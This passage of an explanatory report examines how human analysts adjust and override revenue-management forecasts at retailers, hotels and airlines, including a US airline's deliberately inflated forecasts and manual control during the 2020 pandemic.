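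| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward adjustments at the manufacturers reduced the median error but increased the mean, because a few very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) call such cases "big losses", where someone moves a forecast in the wrong direction or far past the correct value.

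Optimism explained much of the difference between upward and downward adjustments. Of the forecasts that staff raised, 66 percent at the manufacturers and 83 percent at the retailer ended up above actual sales. When staff lowered a forecast, they more often cut too little than too much, and a cut that is too small still reduces the error. If the software forecasts 100 sales and actual sales are 80, lowering the forecast to 90 halves the error. If actual sales are 110, raising the forecast to 130 doubles the error.

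When staff at the manufacturers adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, a third of their adjustments in the next period were also in the wrong direction, so expecting the right events a month too early does not fully explain their errors.

Some of the retailer's forecasts may have been too high because its staff often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the amount they expected to sell. An airline analyst can similarly raise a forecast to make the optimizer protect more seats. Comparing that forecast with sales does not measure how well the analyst predicts demand, because the analyst was not trying to predict it.

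The software's forecasts were also poor in places. At the retailer, assuming that this week's sales would equal last week's gave smaller errors than the software did. Staff therefore had reason to distrust it, but their upward adjustments about doubled its errors.

### Large and small adjustments

Fildes and colleagues treated the size of an adjustment as a rough sign of how much staff trusted their information. They split the adjustments at the median size and checked how often each half moved the forecast in the right direction:

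| Adjustment | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the small upward adjustments at the retailer made the forecast more accurate. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting only for important information that the model lacks and avoiding small changes.

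The second half of that advice has better support than the first. When Fildes and colleagues removed the smaller half of the adjustments from a later set of forecasts, accuracy did not reliably improve. The mean error on forecasts that the manufacturers had lowered rose from 29.8 to 36.0 percent, because many of the small cuts had been correct. A rule against small adjustments would also not have prevented the large upward mistakes that caused most of the harm to accuracy.

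Cutting every adjustment in half had mixed results too. At the retailer, it reduced the mean error on raised forecasts from 47.7 to 38.5 percent but increased it on lowered ones from 23.6 to 27.8 percent. A statistical correction that estimated how much weight to give each company's upward and downward adjustments did better, with errors of 27.4 percent on raised forecasts and 18.9 percent on lowered ones. The software alone had an error of 30.3 percent on the raised forecasts, so even after this correction the staff's information improved accuracy there only slightly.

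Earlier experiments that Fildes and colleagues reviewed help explain why people adjust forecasts without new information. People see patterns in random variation and try to correct for them. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept making these corrections even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Adjustments tended to help when people had reliable information about a coming event, such as a promotion, and sales were steady enough for its effect to stand out.

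Analysts can adjust a forecast too much even when their information is reliable. Suppose an analyst hears that a trade fair, which has an even chance of taking place, would bring ten more high-fare customers to the two-fare flight. Compared with knowing whether the fair will happen, ignoring the rumor costs about $330 in expected revenue, and adding all ten customers to the forecast costs about $290. Adding five costs about $160, even though the actual increase will be either ten or zero.

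### Group bookings and special events at hotels

Hotels are more closely comparable to airlines because they also sell a fixed number of places that lose their value on a set date. Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts*, analyzed about 20 million forecasts from 1,752 hotels, covering stays between March 2014 and April 2017. More frequent overrides were associated with better accuracy for group bookings and during special events, and with worse accuracy for guests who booked individually.

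This is the pattern one would expect if overrides help mainly when people have information the system lacks. A group typically takes ten or more rooms a night under a signed agreement, so a hotel manager can phone the organizer and ask how many people are still coming. Managers can't do this for all the individual travelers who might book next month, but the system can forecast their demand from a long booking history.

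The study did not assign overrides at random. Managers probably intervene more often on dates when individual demand is unusual, and forecasts for those dates might have been worse anyway. Koupriouchina also found in the earlier thesis that the effect of adjustments differed from hotel to hotel. An airline could use the hotel results as a reason to check its analysts' overrides for groups and events separately from the rest, but would need its own records to know whether the same difference exists.

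### Selling seats in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers know the best possible decision because they control demand. Bearden, Murphy and Rapoport (2008) asked people to sell a limited number of units to customers who arrived one at a time, accepting or refusing each customer's offer. Cleophas and Schüetze report that participants earned 3.23 percent less than the best policy would have. Participants used fairly sophisticated rules, changing the lowest offer they would accept based on the units and time they had left, as a dynamic program does.

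Cleophas and Schüetze repeated this experiment and extended it to conditions more like an airline's. They recruited 180 students, 30 for each of six versions of the task. Each student played 40 rounds, with five units to sell over 40 simulated days, and earned more for better results. Everyone received an accurate forecast of how many customers would come and what range of prices they would pay. In some versions, the number of arrivals changed over time. In others, the average price customers would pay rose from €2.50 at the start to €12.50 by the end, much as late-booking business travelers pay more for a flight.

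| Task | Arrivals | Willingness to pay | Revenue below optimum | First 20 rounds | Last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse | Steady | Steady | 2.69% | 2.26% | 3.12% |
| Accept or refuse | Changing | Steady | 2.76% | 3.63% | 1.85% |
| Accept or refuse | Steady | Rising | 5.69% | 7.14% | 4.26% |
| Accept or refuse | Changing | Rising | 4.38% | 6.77% | 1.91% |
| Set a price | Steady | Steady | 5.32% | 4.56% | 6.09% |
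| Set a price | Changing | Rising | 3.72% | 5.14% | 2.31% |

For the two pricing tasks, the paper's comparison with simple rules gives larger gaps, 7.45 and 6.38 percent.

Changes in arrivals did little harm, but when arrivals were steady, rising willingness to pay roughly doubled the loss. When both arrivals and willingness to pay were steady, 75 percent of the students' errors were refusing customers they should have accepted. When willingness to pay rose, 81 percent of errors were accepting customers they should have refused, and students sold too many units early to customers who offered little. An airline that did the same would sell too many seats to leisure travelers and turn away business travelers.

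A simple program that accepted every offer above one fixed amount did slightly better than the students when arrivals were steady and willingness to pay rose. The researchers had chosen the fixed amount that would earn the most, and the program finished 5.09 percent below the optimum. When willingness to pay stayed constant, the same kind of program trailed the students by almost ten percentage points.

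Students improved with practice when demand changed over time. In one version, they cut their loss from 6.77 to 1.91 percent. An airline analyst would find it harder to learn this way. The students faced the same pattern of demand 40 times in two hours and saw their revenue after every sale, while an analyst may wait months for a flight to depart.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about overrides. The students had no recommendation to correct and no information beyond what the optimal program used, so on average they could at best equal it. Real analysts sometimes have extra information. The students' losses are therefore mostly evidence about what happens when people do the optimization themselves, for instance by closing a fare class or setting a bid price by hand. The losses add to the case for adjusting the forecast instead.

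Analysts also watch many flights at once. Cleophas and Schüetze cite a 2011 experiment by Elliot Bendoly, who measured participants' stress through physiological signs. Stress and errors rose when people handled more tasks at the same time and when they had a lot left to sell near the end.

### How screen design changes adjustments

Factors unrelated to demand can affect whether people adjust a forecast. Schwartz and Cohen (2004), in *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, gave 57 experienced hotel revenue managers the same computer forecasts on four different screens. The computer responded either quickly or slowly, with or without a chart on the screen.

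Managers with a slow computer and no chart changed the forecasts least, about half as much as those with a fast computer and a chart. Managers with a slow computer and an interactive chart changed them most. Everyone saw the same predictions, so differences in the forecasts could not have caused this. Each group had only about 14 people, so the exact ratio is uncertain, and Koupriouchina notes that the experiment used simulated data. The experiment measured how much managers adjusted the forecasts, so it does not show which screen would produce better forecasts for an airline.

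An airline that installs a new screen along with a new forecasting model could easily misread the result. If overrides fall by half, managers may conclude that analysts trust the new model more, when the cause may be that the new screen leaves out a chart the old one showed.

### Whether many overrides lose money

The trade press has often warned that analysts' interventions do harm. Bacon wrote in one column that academic studies had measured a negative value for many interventions, and in another, *How to avoid bias when revenue management is a 'human activity'*, that some studies had found that intervention made performance worse. Neither column names a study. Reuters Events' *Why being passive can be unhealthy for revenue management* acknowledges that overrides are often too frequent or too large, but defends them on the grounds that models respond slowly to market changes.

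Bacon plausibly attributes some of the harm to managers worrying more about empty seats than about seats sold too cheaply, because empty seats are easier to notice. The students who sold too early made the same kind of error, although they had no boss who might complain about empty seats.

Good evidence shows that many individual adjustments do harm. At the four companies, roughly a third of adjustments went in the wrong direction, and some of the others overshot badly enough to make the forecast worse. In Holm's overbooking data, the closest airline example, analysts' changes lost about $33 for every $10,000 the airline could have earned.

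This does not mean that analysts as a group lose money. In the earlier trade-fair example, a correct increase of ten customers gains the airline about $660, and a mistaken one costs it about $570. If analysts made 100 such adjustments and 34 were wrong, the usual rate for the manufacturers' upward changes, the airline would gain about $24,000. If 51 were wrong, as at the retailer, it would gain only about $3,300, or $33 per adjustment, which might not pay for the analysts' time.

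To judge its own analysts' adjustments, an airline needs to know why they made each one as well as what happened afterwards. Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had software with a field for notes, but staff used it only occasionally and could not explain their past adjustments from their notes. The researchers suggested requiring staff to choose a reason from a standard list, which might also discourage them from making adjustments without one.

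## A large US airline whose analysts raised almost every forecast

At the large US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, the forecasts for 93 percent of flights started out too high, because analysts had raised them. A manager told the researchers that the analysts did this deliberately to compensate for a known flaw in the optimizer.

The study appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024 and covers 470 domestic routes in 2018 and 2019. The researchers had the airline's bookings, fares, forecasts and daily seat allocations, more than a billion records of clicks on its website, and its optimizer's code. The airline remained anonymous and kept the right to delete confidential information, but the researchers declared no material financial ties to it.

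### Six sets of numbers for every domestic route

The revenue management department used a demand model with two kinds of customer, business and leisure, to produce forecasts for the airline's optimizer, EMSR-b. All domestic routes shared six sets of parameters, so a small route with one flight a day could have the same parameters as the airline's busiest and most competitive route.

In the model, demand varied with the day of the week and the time left before departure, but not with the season or the date. A flight on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving started with the same forecast as one on an ordinary Wednesday in February. Only the analysts could correct this. They did so at seven-day intervals before departure, after looking at how recent flights had performed. In an October 2022 draft, Hortaçsu and colleagues counted more than six kinds of adjustment. The most common one raised or lowered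 the forecasts for many routes and dates at once.

To measure how far off the adjusted forecasts were, the researchers compared the bookings a forecast implied at the price on sale with the bookings the airline received at that price. If the forecast implied 125 bookings and the airline received 100, the bias was 25 percent. Comparing the two at the same price avoids much of the circularity in scoring airline forecasts.

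The average bias was about 25 percent early in the booking period and shrank to 7 percent close to departure. It was somewhat larger on routes where another airline also flew nonstop. Analysts nearly always created the bias by multiplying the forecasts for all routes by a common factor. Unlike adding ten customers to one flight because of a trade fair, this requires no knowledge of a particular flight, and a programmer could have built the increase into the software.

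### How a wrong forecast can correct a price

Suppose a 100-seat flight has fares of $150 and $100. Sixty people would pay $150 if they had to, another 20 would pay at most $100, and everyone buys the cheapest ticket on sale. The airline forecasts all this correctly, with a standard deviation of 15 for the first group. EMSR-b protects about 54 seats for the $150 customers and offers the other 46 at $100.

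The first people to book all pay $100, including those who would have paid more. When the optimizer runs again the next day, fewer customers are left to book, so it protects fewer seats and the cheap class stays open. By departure, 80 people have paid $100 each, for a total of $8,000. If the airline had never opened the cheap class, 60 people would have paid $150 each, for a total of $9,000.

The elasticity of demand measures how customers respond to price. It is the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in price. Here a 50 percent increase in price reduces sales by 25 percent, so the elasticity is −0.5. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity lies between −1 and 0. An airline that cared only about the revenue from that flight would never choose a price at which demand is inelastic, because it could charge slightly more and earn more from fewer passengers.

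EMSR-b can choose it because the method ignores customers who switch between classes, the same flaw that causes a spiral-down. It also treats each day's calculation as the last, although it will run again the next morning. Because it handles each flight separately, heavy bookings on one of a route's two daily flights did not change the price of the other.

Raising the forecast makes the optimizer protect more seats. If the plane in the example had only 70 seats, the correct forecast would leave about 16 on sale at $100 at first, and a forecast 25 percent higher would leave one or two. On the 100-seat plane, the higher forecast would still leave about 31, so customers would still see the $100 price. The airline would have to overstate demand by nearly 80 percent to close the $100 class on that plane from the start.

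The bias shrank as departure approached, which also fits the manager's explanation. In the October 2022 draft, the researchers argued that the optimizer undervalues seats most when departure is far off, because it doesn't account for later chances to change the price. As the plane fills, each sale also raises the value of the remaining seats by more, so the analysts don't need to exaggerate as much to get the same effect.

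### Fares that the airline's own model called too low

The revenue management department would have had less to correct if the pricing department had filed higher fares. But pricing staff chose fares without using the airline's demand estimates, as a manager confirmed by email in December 2022. The researchers used the revenue management department's model to calculate the elasticity of demand at the lowest fare on each menu. Demand would have been inelastic in 98 percent of the sample if the optimizer had sold seats at these fares, compared with 38 percent at the prices customers actually saw.

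In *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, a University of California, Berkeley article, Walsh (2023) credits the inflated forecasts with removing roughly 60 percent of the underpriced tickets. That figure is an upper limit, and the study itself gives it as "up to 60%". The 98 percent describes a hypothetical airline that always sells its cheapest fare, but even an accurate forecast closes the cheap classes on a busy flight. Some of the difference also came from flights that happened to sell better than usual.

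The two departments did not always use the same list of fares either. In 11.7 percent of seat allocations, the optimizer used fares that the airline no longer sold. For example, the pricing department might raise the lowest fare from $100 to $150 while the optimizer's list still shows $100. The optimizer then releases only one seat at the lowest fare, and customers find a single seat at $150, though the optimizer might have released several if its list had been up to date. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of combining large, frequently updated inputs from several computer systems. According to their 2022 draft, the problem was persistent on about a third of the routes.

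Even a correct change in the optimizer's estimate of a seat's value often did not change the price, because the fares on the menu were far apart. When the estimate moved by more than $100, the price changed only about 20 percent of the time.

### Changing one department's input at a time

To test whether the inflated forecasts raised revenue, the researchers needed to know how customers would respond to prices the airline had not charged. They estimated this for 140 routes where the airline had no nonstop competitor. They used website searches to estimate how many people were looking for a flight, and bookings to estimate how many would buy at each price. They then simulated every departure date 10,000 times, using the airline's own code to set prices and changing only the forecasts or only the fares.

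| Change to the airline's actual inputs | Revenue | Tickets sold |
|---|---|---|
| Cut forecasts by 25% | −0.5% | +0.4% |
| Cut forecasts by 50% | −0.9% | +0.8% |
| Cut forecasts by 75% | −1.3% | +1.1% |
| Double forecasts | About +1% | Not reported |
| Remove fares at which the airline's model shows inelastic demand | −0.9% | −8.1% |

Lower forecasts reduced revenue because leisure travelers bought more of the seats early, leaving fewer for people who booked late and would have paid more. But the loss was small. Cutting forecasts by 20 percent undoes a 25 percent exaggeration, so by these estimates the analysts' inflated forecasts added less than half a percent to revenue.

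In many of the simulations, the optimizer offered the same low fare whatever the forecast, because the planes had spare seats. Flights in the whole sample left 82 percent full on average. The researchers also estimated an average elasticity of −1.1, which means a 1 percent price increase reduces ticket sales by 1.1 percent and barely changes revenue. These results make United's 2016 test, in which doubling some forecasts made almost no difference, more plausible.

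Removing fares judged too low raised revenue on only nine of the 140 routes, because the rule for removing them came from the airline's demand model, which was wrong about leisure travelers. The airline's forecasts implied that these customers were less than half as sensitive to price as the researchers estimated, so the rule removed some cheap fares that were worth offering. For the same reason, the 98 percent figure probably overstates how many of the airline's lowest fares were mistakes.

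The size of this loss is uncertain. In the October 2022 draft, which covered 39 routes, removing the low fares reduced revenue by 5 percent instead of 0.9 percent. In another test in that draft, the researchers gave the optimizer their own, more detailed demand estimates, and revenue rose by less than 2 percent, whereas simply cutting the airline's forecasts reduced it. Scaling down an inflated forecast does not correct its errors about particular routes and customers.

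### Overconfidence or a workaround

Overconfident analysts would also produce forecasts that are persistently too high. When staff at the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied raised a forecast, it usually ended up above actual sales, and nobody there was compensating for EMSR-b. The shrinking bias also fits this explanation, since optimistic analysts would gradually correct their forecasts as bookings came in.

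An analyst who was too optimistic about demand would probably raise forecasts for some routes much more than others, but this airline's analysts mostly raised them all together. They also had reasons not to raise forecasts. The airline used forecast bias as a performance measure, and the researchers saw analysts quickly lower forecasts that were more than 50 percent too high. Managers also tracked how full the planes were, which should have encouraged low forecasts, because low forecasts put more cheap seats on sale.

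The manager's account is the only direct evidence of what the analysts intended, and it dates from July 2021, almost two years after the last flights in the data. It could be a flattering explanation of a habit. Still, the account and the common factor together make it more likely that the workaround was deliberate.

The researchers changed their minds about how well the workaround worked. In a 2022 seminar abstract, Hortaçsu and colleagues wrote that the teams did not optimally account for each other's biases. By January 2023, they described the low fares and high forecasts as the departments' best responses to each other. In the September 2023 version, they dropped that claim for a narrower one, that none of the reductions in bias they tried would have raised revenue. Doubling the forecasts would have earned about 1 percent more, so raising them was useful, but the analysts had not found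 the best amount.

This seems to contradict the proof in *Can demand forecast accuracy be linked to airline revenue?* that the most accurate forecast earns the most money. The optimizer probably explains the difference. In the $150 and $100 example, the airline's forecast of average demand is exactly right, but EMSR-b still sells every ticket too cheaply.

### Whether the airline should have replaced its optimizer

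A workaround that recovers half a percent of revenue can make a much larger problem harder to notice. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated replacing an airline's whole process with dynamic programming on routes with no more than two flights a day. Revenue rose by 13 percent while ticket sales fell by 14 percent. Leisure travelers were 9 percent better off because they paid less when booking early, while business travelers were 29 percent worse off. The combined benefit to the airline and its customers fell by 11 percent.

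No airline could have bought a system in 2019 and expected to earn that 13 percent. The simulation switched at the same time to the researchers' demand estimates, a new list of fares, and prices that took both of the day's flights into account. It also left out competitors' reactions, cancellations and overbooking. It could not handle routes with more than two flights a day, because the program would have had to value an average of 40 billion combinations of seats and time. The airline's existing system, which handled each flight separately, already needed more than five hours a day. About half of the airline's tickets were sold through travel agents and other outside sellers, whose reservation systems required a fixed list of fares.

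Instead of raising its forecasts, the airline could have adjusted the fares used to set booking limits, a method Fiig and colleagues published in 2010. Rennie and colleagues say a version of EMSR-b that uses this adjustment is widely accepted in practice. In the $150 and $100 example, opening the cheap class brings in 20 more passengers but loses $1,000, so the adjusted fare is −$50 and the class stays closed even with an accurate forecast. Hortaçsu and colleagues did not simulate this adjustment, so its value to the airline is unknown. It would also have depended on a better estimate of how leisure travelers respond to price than the airline had.

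Fare adjustment would also have avoided a side effect of the workaround. Anyone who used the inflated forecasts for another purpose, such as choosing the size of a plane, would have planned for too many passengers.

### What analysts added, and routes with rivals

The study did not compare the airline with another airline, or even a set of flights, that had no analysts. When the researchers cut the forecasts, they scaled them all down together, which kept the differences the analysts had added between busy and quiet weeks. The half-percent figure therefore estimates only the effect of the exaggeration. Telling the system about Thanksgiving may have been worth far more, but nobody has measured it. Even a large figure would not show that the airline needed people for this task, because a better demand model could have included the calendar.

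The revenue simulations also leave out the 40 percent of routes on which another airline flew nonstop. On those routes, the forecasts were more inflated and demand was more often inelastic. A competitor might also have responded to price changes. The researchers treated connecting passengers as fixed, although they make up more than half the traffic on a typical route in the study. The data end in August 2019, so they cannot show whether the airline still inflated its forecasts in 2026.

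Hortaçsu and Williams, who co-wrote the study, modeled competing airlines in *Dynamic Price Competition*, a working paper with Jose Betancourt and Aniko Öry. They found that rivals that adjust their prices to how many seats each has left can sell those seats too quickly. When the simulated airlines instead used simple pricing rules modeled on those of a large airline, their revenue was 4 to 5 percent higher. The economist Juan Ortner noted in *Discussion of "Dynamic Price Competition"*, a set of slides on an early version of the paper, that customers also did better under the simple rules. A more sophisticated optimizer might therefore raise revenue a lot for an airline with a route to itself, but could lower it for two competitors that both installed one.

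## The collapse of demand forecasts in 2020

Seven months after the last flights in that study, the COVID-19 pandemic wiped out most of the demand that revenue management systems manage. Forecasts based on past bookings failed on almost every route at once, and several airlines had analysts decide by hand again which fares to sell. A United manager said the analysts were doing better than the software, but no airline appears to have published figures that would test this.

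### How far demand fell

US airlines carried 3.0 million passengers in April 2020, down from 76.1 million a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Preliminary Air Traffic Data, April 2020* (2020). The previous low in the bureau's records, which go back to 1974, was 14.6 million in February 1975.

Airlines cut flights in 2020, but demand fell further. According to *Air Passenger Market Analysis* (2020) from IATA, the airlines' international trade association, worldwide traffic in April was 94.3 percent lower than a year earlier, and capacity was 87 percent lower. The average load factor, the share of seats filled, fell from 83 to 36.6 percent. On US domestic flights it fell from about 86 to 13.5 percent. Traffic only partly recovered that year, and IATA (2021) reported that the 2020 total was 65.9 percent below 2019.

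Customers also changed when they booked. Garrow (2022), in *Innovations in Airline Revenue Management Since 2020*, described lead times of 80 days at the start of the pandemic and 30 days when very few people were flying. INFORMS's *Airline response to COVID-19* (2021) put the booking horizon at around ten days. The search site Skyscanner said in November 2020 that less than seven days was becoming normal, according to Aviation Week's *Crisis Changes Airline Booking Trends; Pent-Up Demand Awaits Opportunities To Travel*. These figures probably cover different groups of customers, but any change of this size makes a forecast inaccurate. For example, if flights have usually had 80 percent of their bookings ten days before departure, a system with eight bookings at that point forecasts a total of ten. If customers now wait, and only 20 percent of them have booked by then, the true total is 40.

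### Why the systems failed

The first demand forecasts of the pandemic were far too high because they were based on flights that had departed before it. A system can correct its forecasts using new bookings, but this takes time. *COVID Task Force 2*, a spring 2020 post by PROS, a large vendor of revenue management software, gave 8 to 16 weeks as the usual learning period for the company's forecaster. An airline could speed up the learning, but the system would then treat the empty planes as a seasonal pattern and forecast another slump for the following spring. The airline could instead slow the learning so that the system ignored the slump, but that would work only if the disruption lasted just a few weeks.

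Lockdown data keeps forecasts too low even after customers return. Suppose a system forecasts demand for the $400 fare on the two-fare flight by averaging the last ten departures. Seven had 40 high-fare customers each, and three flew during a lockdown with none. The forecast falls to 28, and the system protects 31 seats instead of 43. Once demand is back to normal, this error costs about $930 a flight. An airline that kept only two years of full data, as United did in 2016, would have had no normal spring left in its database by 2022.

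Mass cancellations also distorted the records. Customers had booked spring flights as usual before they or the airline canceled, so the database showed normal early sales followed by almost no passengers. A system trained on those flights would predict similar losses in the future. With a predicted loss of 10 percent, it can accept 111 bookings for 100 seats. At 40 percent it can accept 166, and the airline will have to turn people away at the gate once customers start showing up again.

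Schedules also kept changing. Eric Ruhlin, United's managing director of revenue decision support, explained that airlines kept more flights on sale than they would operate, waited to see how demand developed and then cut the schedule. This works poorly with an optimizer that values seats on each flight separately. Suppose a route has three daily flights with 100 seats each, and the airline expects 30 passengers on each. With so many empty seats, the optimizer sells all 90 tickets at the lowest fare. The airline then cancels two of the flights and moves everyone to the third, which has only ten seats left and little revenue.

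The last problem was that the optimizer had no scarce seats to ration, which even an accurate forecast would not have solved. PROS's *COVID Task Force 7*, published in 2021, pointed out that a large surplus of seats could drive the bid price to zero, and that this is no help to an airline, which would not sell below $0 anyway.

The traditional optimizer therefore opens its cheapest classes. Low fares normally attract some additional customers, but in 2020 they often could not, because borders were closed and many people were afraid to travel. Guerrini, McCaleb and colleagues, consultants at BCG, warned that the usual price cuts were "fruitless when there is no demand to stimulate".

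Suppose 20 people have to fly on the two-fare flight and would each pay $400, and nobody else would fly at any price. An optimizer with a correct forecast protects about 23 seats and offers the other 77 at $160. All 20 customers pay $160, and the flight earns $3,200 instead of $8,000. An analyst can prevent this by closing the $160 class. The analyst needs to know only that the lower fare will bring in nobody new, and can decide this without a precise forecast.

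### What airlines and vendors did

KLM vice president Sander Stomph said that the airline's old booking curves no longer applied and that the data used to train machine-learning algorithms were no longer valid. Richard Cleaz-Savoyen of Air Canada said that his airline's revenue management became "manual and very much micromanaged on a day-by-day basis".

United "turned off" its forecasts early in the pandemic, when it had far more seats than passengers, according to its 2022 slides. Dave Bartels, who ran the airline's pricing and revenue management, told a conference in November 2020 that historical data were "pretty useless" and that United was doing much more by hand. It is hard to tell how big a change this was, because Cranky Flier reported in 2016 that analysts were already intervening on more than two-thirds of United's flights.

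Vendors tried to keep pandemic data out of the historical records their systems used to forecast demand. Amadeus, a travel technology company in Madrid, froze its record of departed flights, so the forecast stayed at its pre-pandemic level and analysts corrected it with overrides. A wrong forecast is easier to correct if it doesn't change. For example, an analyst who expects a quarter of normal demand can multiply a frozen forecast of 40 customers by 0.25 to get ten. If the system had already lowered its forecast to 20, the same override would give five, which is too low.

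PROS recommended censoring, in which the airline lists the dates, routes and places of sale that the forecaster should ignore. The airline had to act quickly because the forecaster typically replaced the raw data on new bookings with a summary after seven days. Removing lockdown bookings after that meant rebuilding the history. Alaska Airlines had a simpler option because it was installing a new Amadeus system. Skift (2020) reported in September that the airline had loaded only limited history and left out the spring cancellations.

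People also used their control to lower fares. In spring 2020, Skift's *U.S. Airlines Selling Cheap Flights Far in Advance to Fill Coffers* described top executives overruling their systems to sell cheap tickets. US airlines first discounted only spring flights, then offered low fares through the following February. Guerrini and colleagues warned that heavy discounts on future peak dates could bring in cash but reduce later revenue.

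Fares provide some indirect evidence of manual control. *How does COVID-19 affect intertemporal price discrimination and price dispersion?* (Gaggero and Luttmann, 2025) tracked 43 million fares on 148 US domestic routes for flights between October 2019 and August 2020. It estimated that fares fell by 57 percent after the United States declared a national emergency on March 13. The estimate compares fares for the same flight before and after that date, so it depends on flights that departed by mid-May. Skift's *Airlines Tweak Their Pricing Strategies to Adopt New Ways to Boost Revenue* reported much smaller drops in average domestic one-way fares. In the second quarter, United's was 10 percent lower than a year earlier and Delta's was 14 percent lower. The two results probably differ because the first measures prices on offer and the second measures tickets people bought, some perhaps before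 the crash.

Before the pandemic, average fares at Alaska, American, Delta and United rose in nearly the same steps as departure approached. From May to July 2020 the pattern became irregular and differed from airline to airline. Gaggero and Luttmann read this as a sign that staff were ignoring their algorithms. That is plausible, although programs that reacted differently to unusual data could produce similar patterns.

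The regular fare steps returned in August 2020, but this does not show that airlines were relying on automatic forecasts again, because the steps come largely from advance-purchase deadlines, which the pricing department attaches to fares regardless of the optimizer's output. Three months later, United still described its work as unusually manual.

### The claim that analysts were beating the system

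The best-known statement in the analysts' favor is Ruhlin's claim that "our analysts can do a better job than the system", quoted in *Q. Can we manage demand in COVID-19 world?* (Yeoman, 2021), an editorial in a revenue management journal. United's systems did not capture COVID-19 case numbers, travel restrictions or schedule uncertainty, and each new wave of the virus changed behavior differently.

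The remark dates from a panel on October 20, 2020, at the annual symposium of AGIFORS, a society for airline operations research. Laurie Garrow and Virginie Lurkin moderated the panel and first published its discussions in *How COVID-19 is impacting and reshaping the airline industry* (2021). Ruhlin introduced the claim with "for this moment, we believe" and limited it to "this area", one part of the work. It was a manager's judgment during a crisis, and Ruhlin cited no test of it. Yeoman went further, suggesting that the future might belong to people because computers cannot deal with uncertainty and rapid change.

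Something similar had happened after the financial crisis of 2008. *Consumer Behaviour and Sales Forecast Accuracy*, a 2010 article by Rowley, Currie and colleagues, said that many companies were turning off automated forecasts and relying on analysts to predict bookings. The evidence was anecdotal and came from members of the Revenue Management Society in the UK, which was not limited to airlines. The article did not report how many companies did this or whether it raised revenue.

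In that crisis, customers kept buying, but they bought different things at different times. Rowley and colleagues therefore advised companies to work out which customer behaviors had changed and which had not, instead of throwing away all their data or waiting for the old patterns to return. Vendors returned to that idea in 2020.

### Whether manual control worked

No airline appears to have published a comparison of revenue under manual and automatic control in 2020. Comparing revenue with the year before would not show which method worked better, because revenue collapsed under both. An airline could have learned more by leaving some randomly chosen markets to the software, but it had little reason to risk scarce cash on forecasts it knew were wrong. Published accounts also omit the number of overrides and the cost of mistaken ones.

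BCG's *Bionic Revenue Management in Travel and Tourism* comes closest to a measured result. It reports that combining analysts' skills with software raised a large airline's revenue per seat-kilometer by 2 to 3 percent a year, and by more when demand was volatile. BCG sells this kind of advice, and the figure predates the pandemic and does not come from analysts working without automatic forecasts.

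Manual control was at least more practical than usual. The major airline in Belobaba's example, with 2,000 legs a day, had 600,000 departures on sale at once. If it had cut its flights by 73 percent, as US airlines did with domestic capacity in April 2020, it would have flown about 540 legs a day. Because most customers were booking in the last ten days before departure, analysts could have concentrated on about 5,400 departures. But the job grew as flights returned. By early January 2021, according to INFORMS, US departures were only 37 percent below normal. At that level, the same airline would have had 12,600 departures to watch. Guerrini and colleagues advised companies to retrain their systems instead of ignoring them, because people could not match software that made millions of price decisions a day.

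Airlines may also have lost some of the people best able to do this work. According to Garrow's slides, nearly 17,000 employees left Delta through a voluntary program, after an average of almost 25 years' service. The slides do not show how many were revenue management analysts, and no airline seems to have published how many analysts it had during the pandemic.

Analysts could probably have helped most by closing cheap classes altogether on nearly empty flights, where moving a booking limit by a few seats changes nothing. Whether to close a class depends on what customers will pay, and Belobaba told the AGIFORS panel that estimating this becomes much more important when demand is low.

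### Managing seats without a reliable forecast

B. Vinod, chief scientist at the travel technology company Sabre until 2020, proposed that airlines temporarily stop relying on accurate forecasts. *An approach to adaptive robust revenue management with continuous demand management* (Vinod, 2021) describes a system that monitors measures such as revenue, yield and market share and alerts staff when one departs from the plan. Staff look for the cause, then change fares, run a promotion, apply an override or change the number of flights. They start with the whole network and work down, because the history of any single flight is no longer much use.

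The goal is to minimize the maximum regret, which is the most the airline could lose compared with the best decision in hindsight. Vinod gives no formula, but the two-fare flight can illustrate the idea. Suppose a route has just reopened, discount customers will fill every seat on offer, and either 5 or 40 people will pay $400. The airline cannot tell which is more likely.

| Seats protected | Loss if 5 people will pay $400 | Loss if 40 people will pay $400 |
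|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0 | $8,400 |
| 26 | $3,360 | $3,360 |
| 40 | $5,600 | $0 |

Protecting 26 seats is never the best choice in hindsight, but it has the smallest worst-case loss. This caution costs the airline money if it knows something about the odds. With a 90 percent chance of 40 high-fare customers, protecting 40 seats loses $560 on average, while protecting 26 loses $3,360.

Vinod's approach also still requires some estimation. One of its warning signs is the share of customers in each class whom the airline has turned away, which should be higher in cheaper classes. If the airline has refused 30 percent of the people who wanted a $250 ticket but only 10 percent of those who wanted one at $160, it is turning away the wrong customers. To calculate these percentages, it needs an estimate of unconstrained demand. A related paper, *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic*,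 acknowledges that airlines would have to apply the approach to find out its true benefits.

### Detecting a sudden change in demand

Analysts often find problems through simple alerts, such as one triggered when a flight's load factor is more than five percentage points above or below last year's. In *Demand change detection in airline revenue management*, Gatti Pinheiro, Fiig and colleagues (2022) criticize this method because analysts have no guidance on setting the threshold, which produces many false alarms if it is too narrow and misses real changes if it is too wide. The alerts also usually check one flight at a time and ignore prices, so a flight may look strong only because the airline has been selling it too cheaply.

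The researchers, several of whom worked at Amadeus, replaced the threshold with a statistical test. Their program calculates how likely the observed bookings would be if the forecast were correct, given the prices on sale. If the result falls outside an acceptable range, it reports a demand shock. The program can combine data from many flights, which makes a real change in demand much easier to distinguish from chance.

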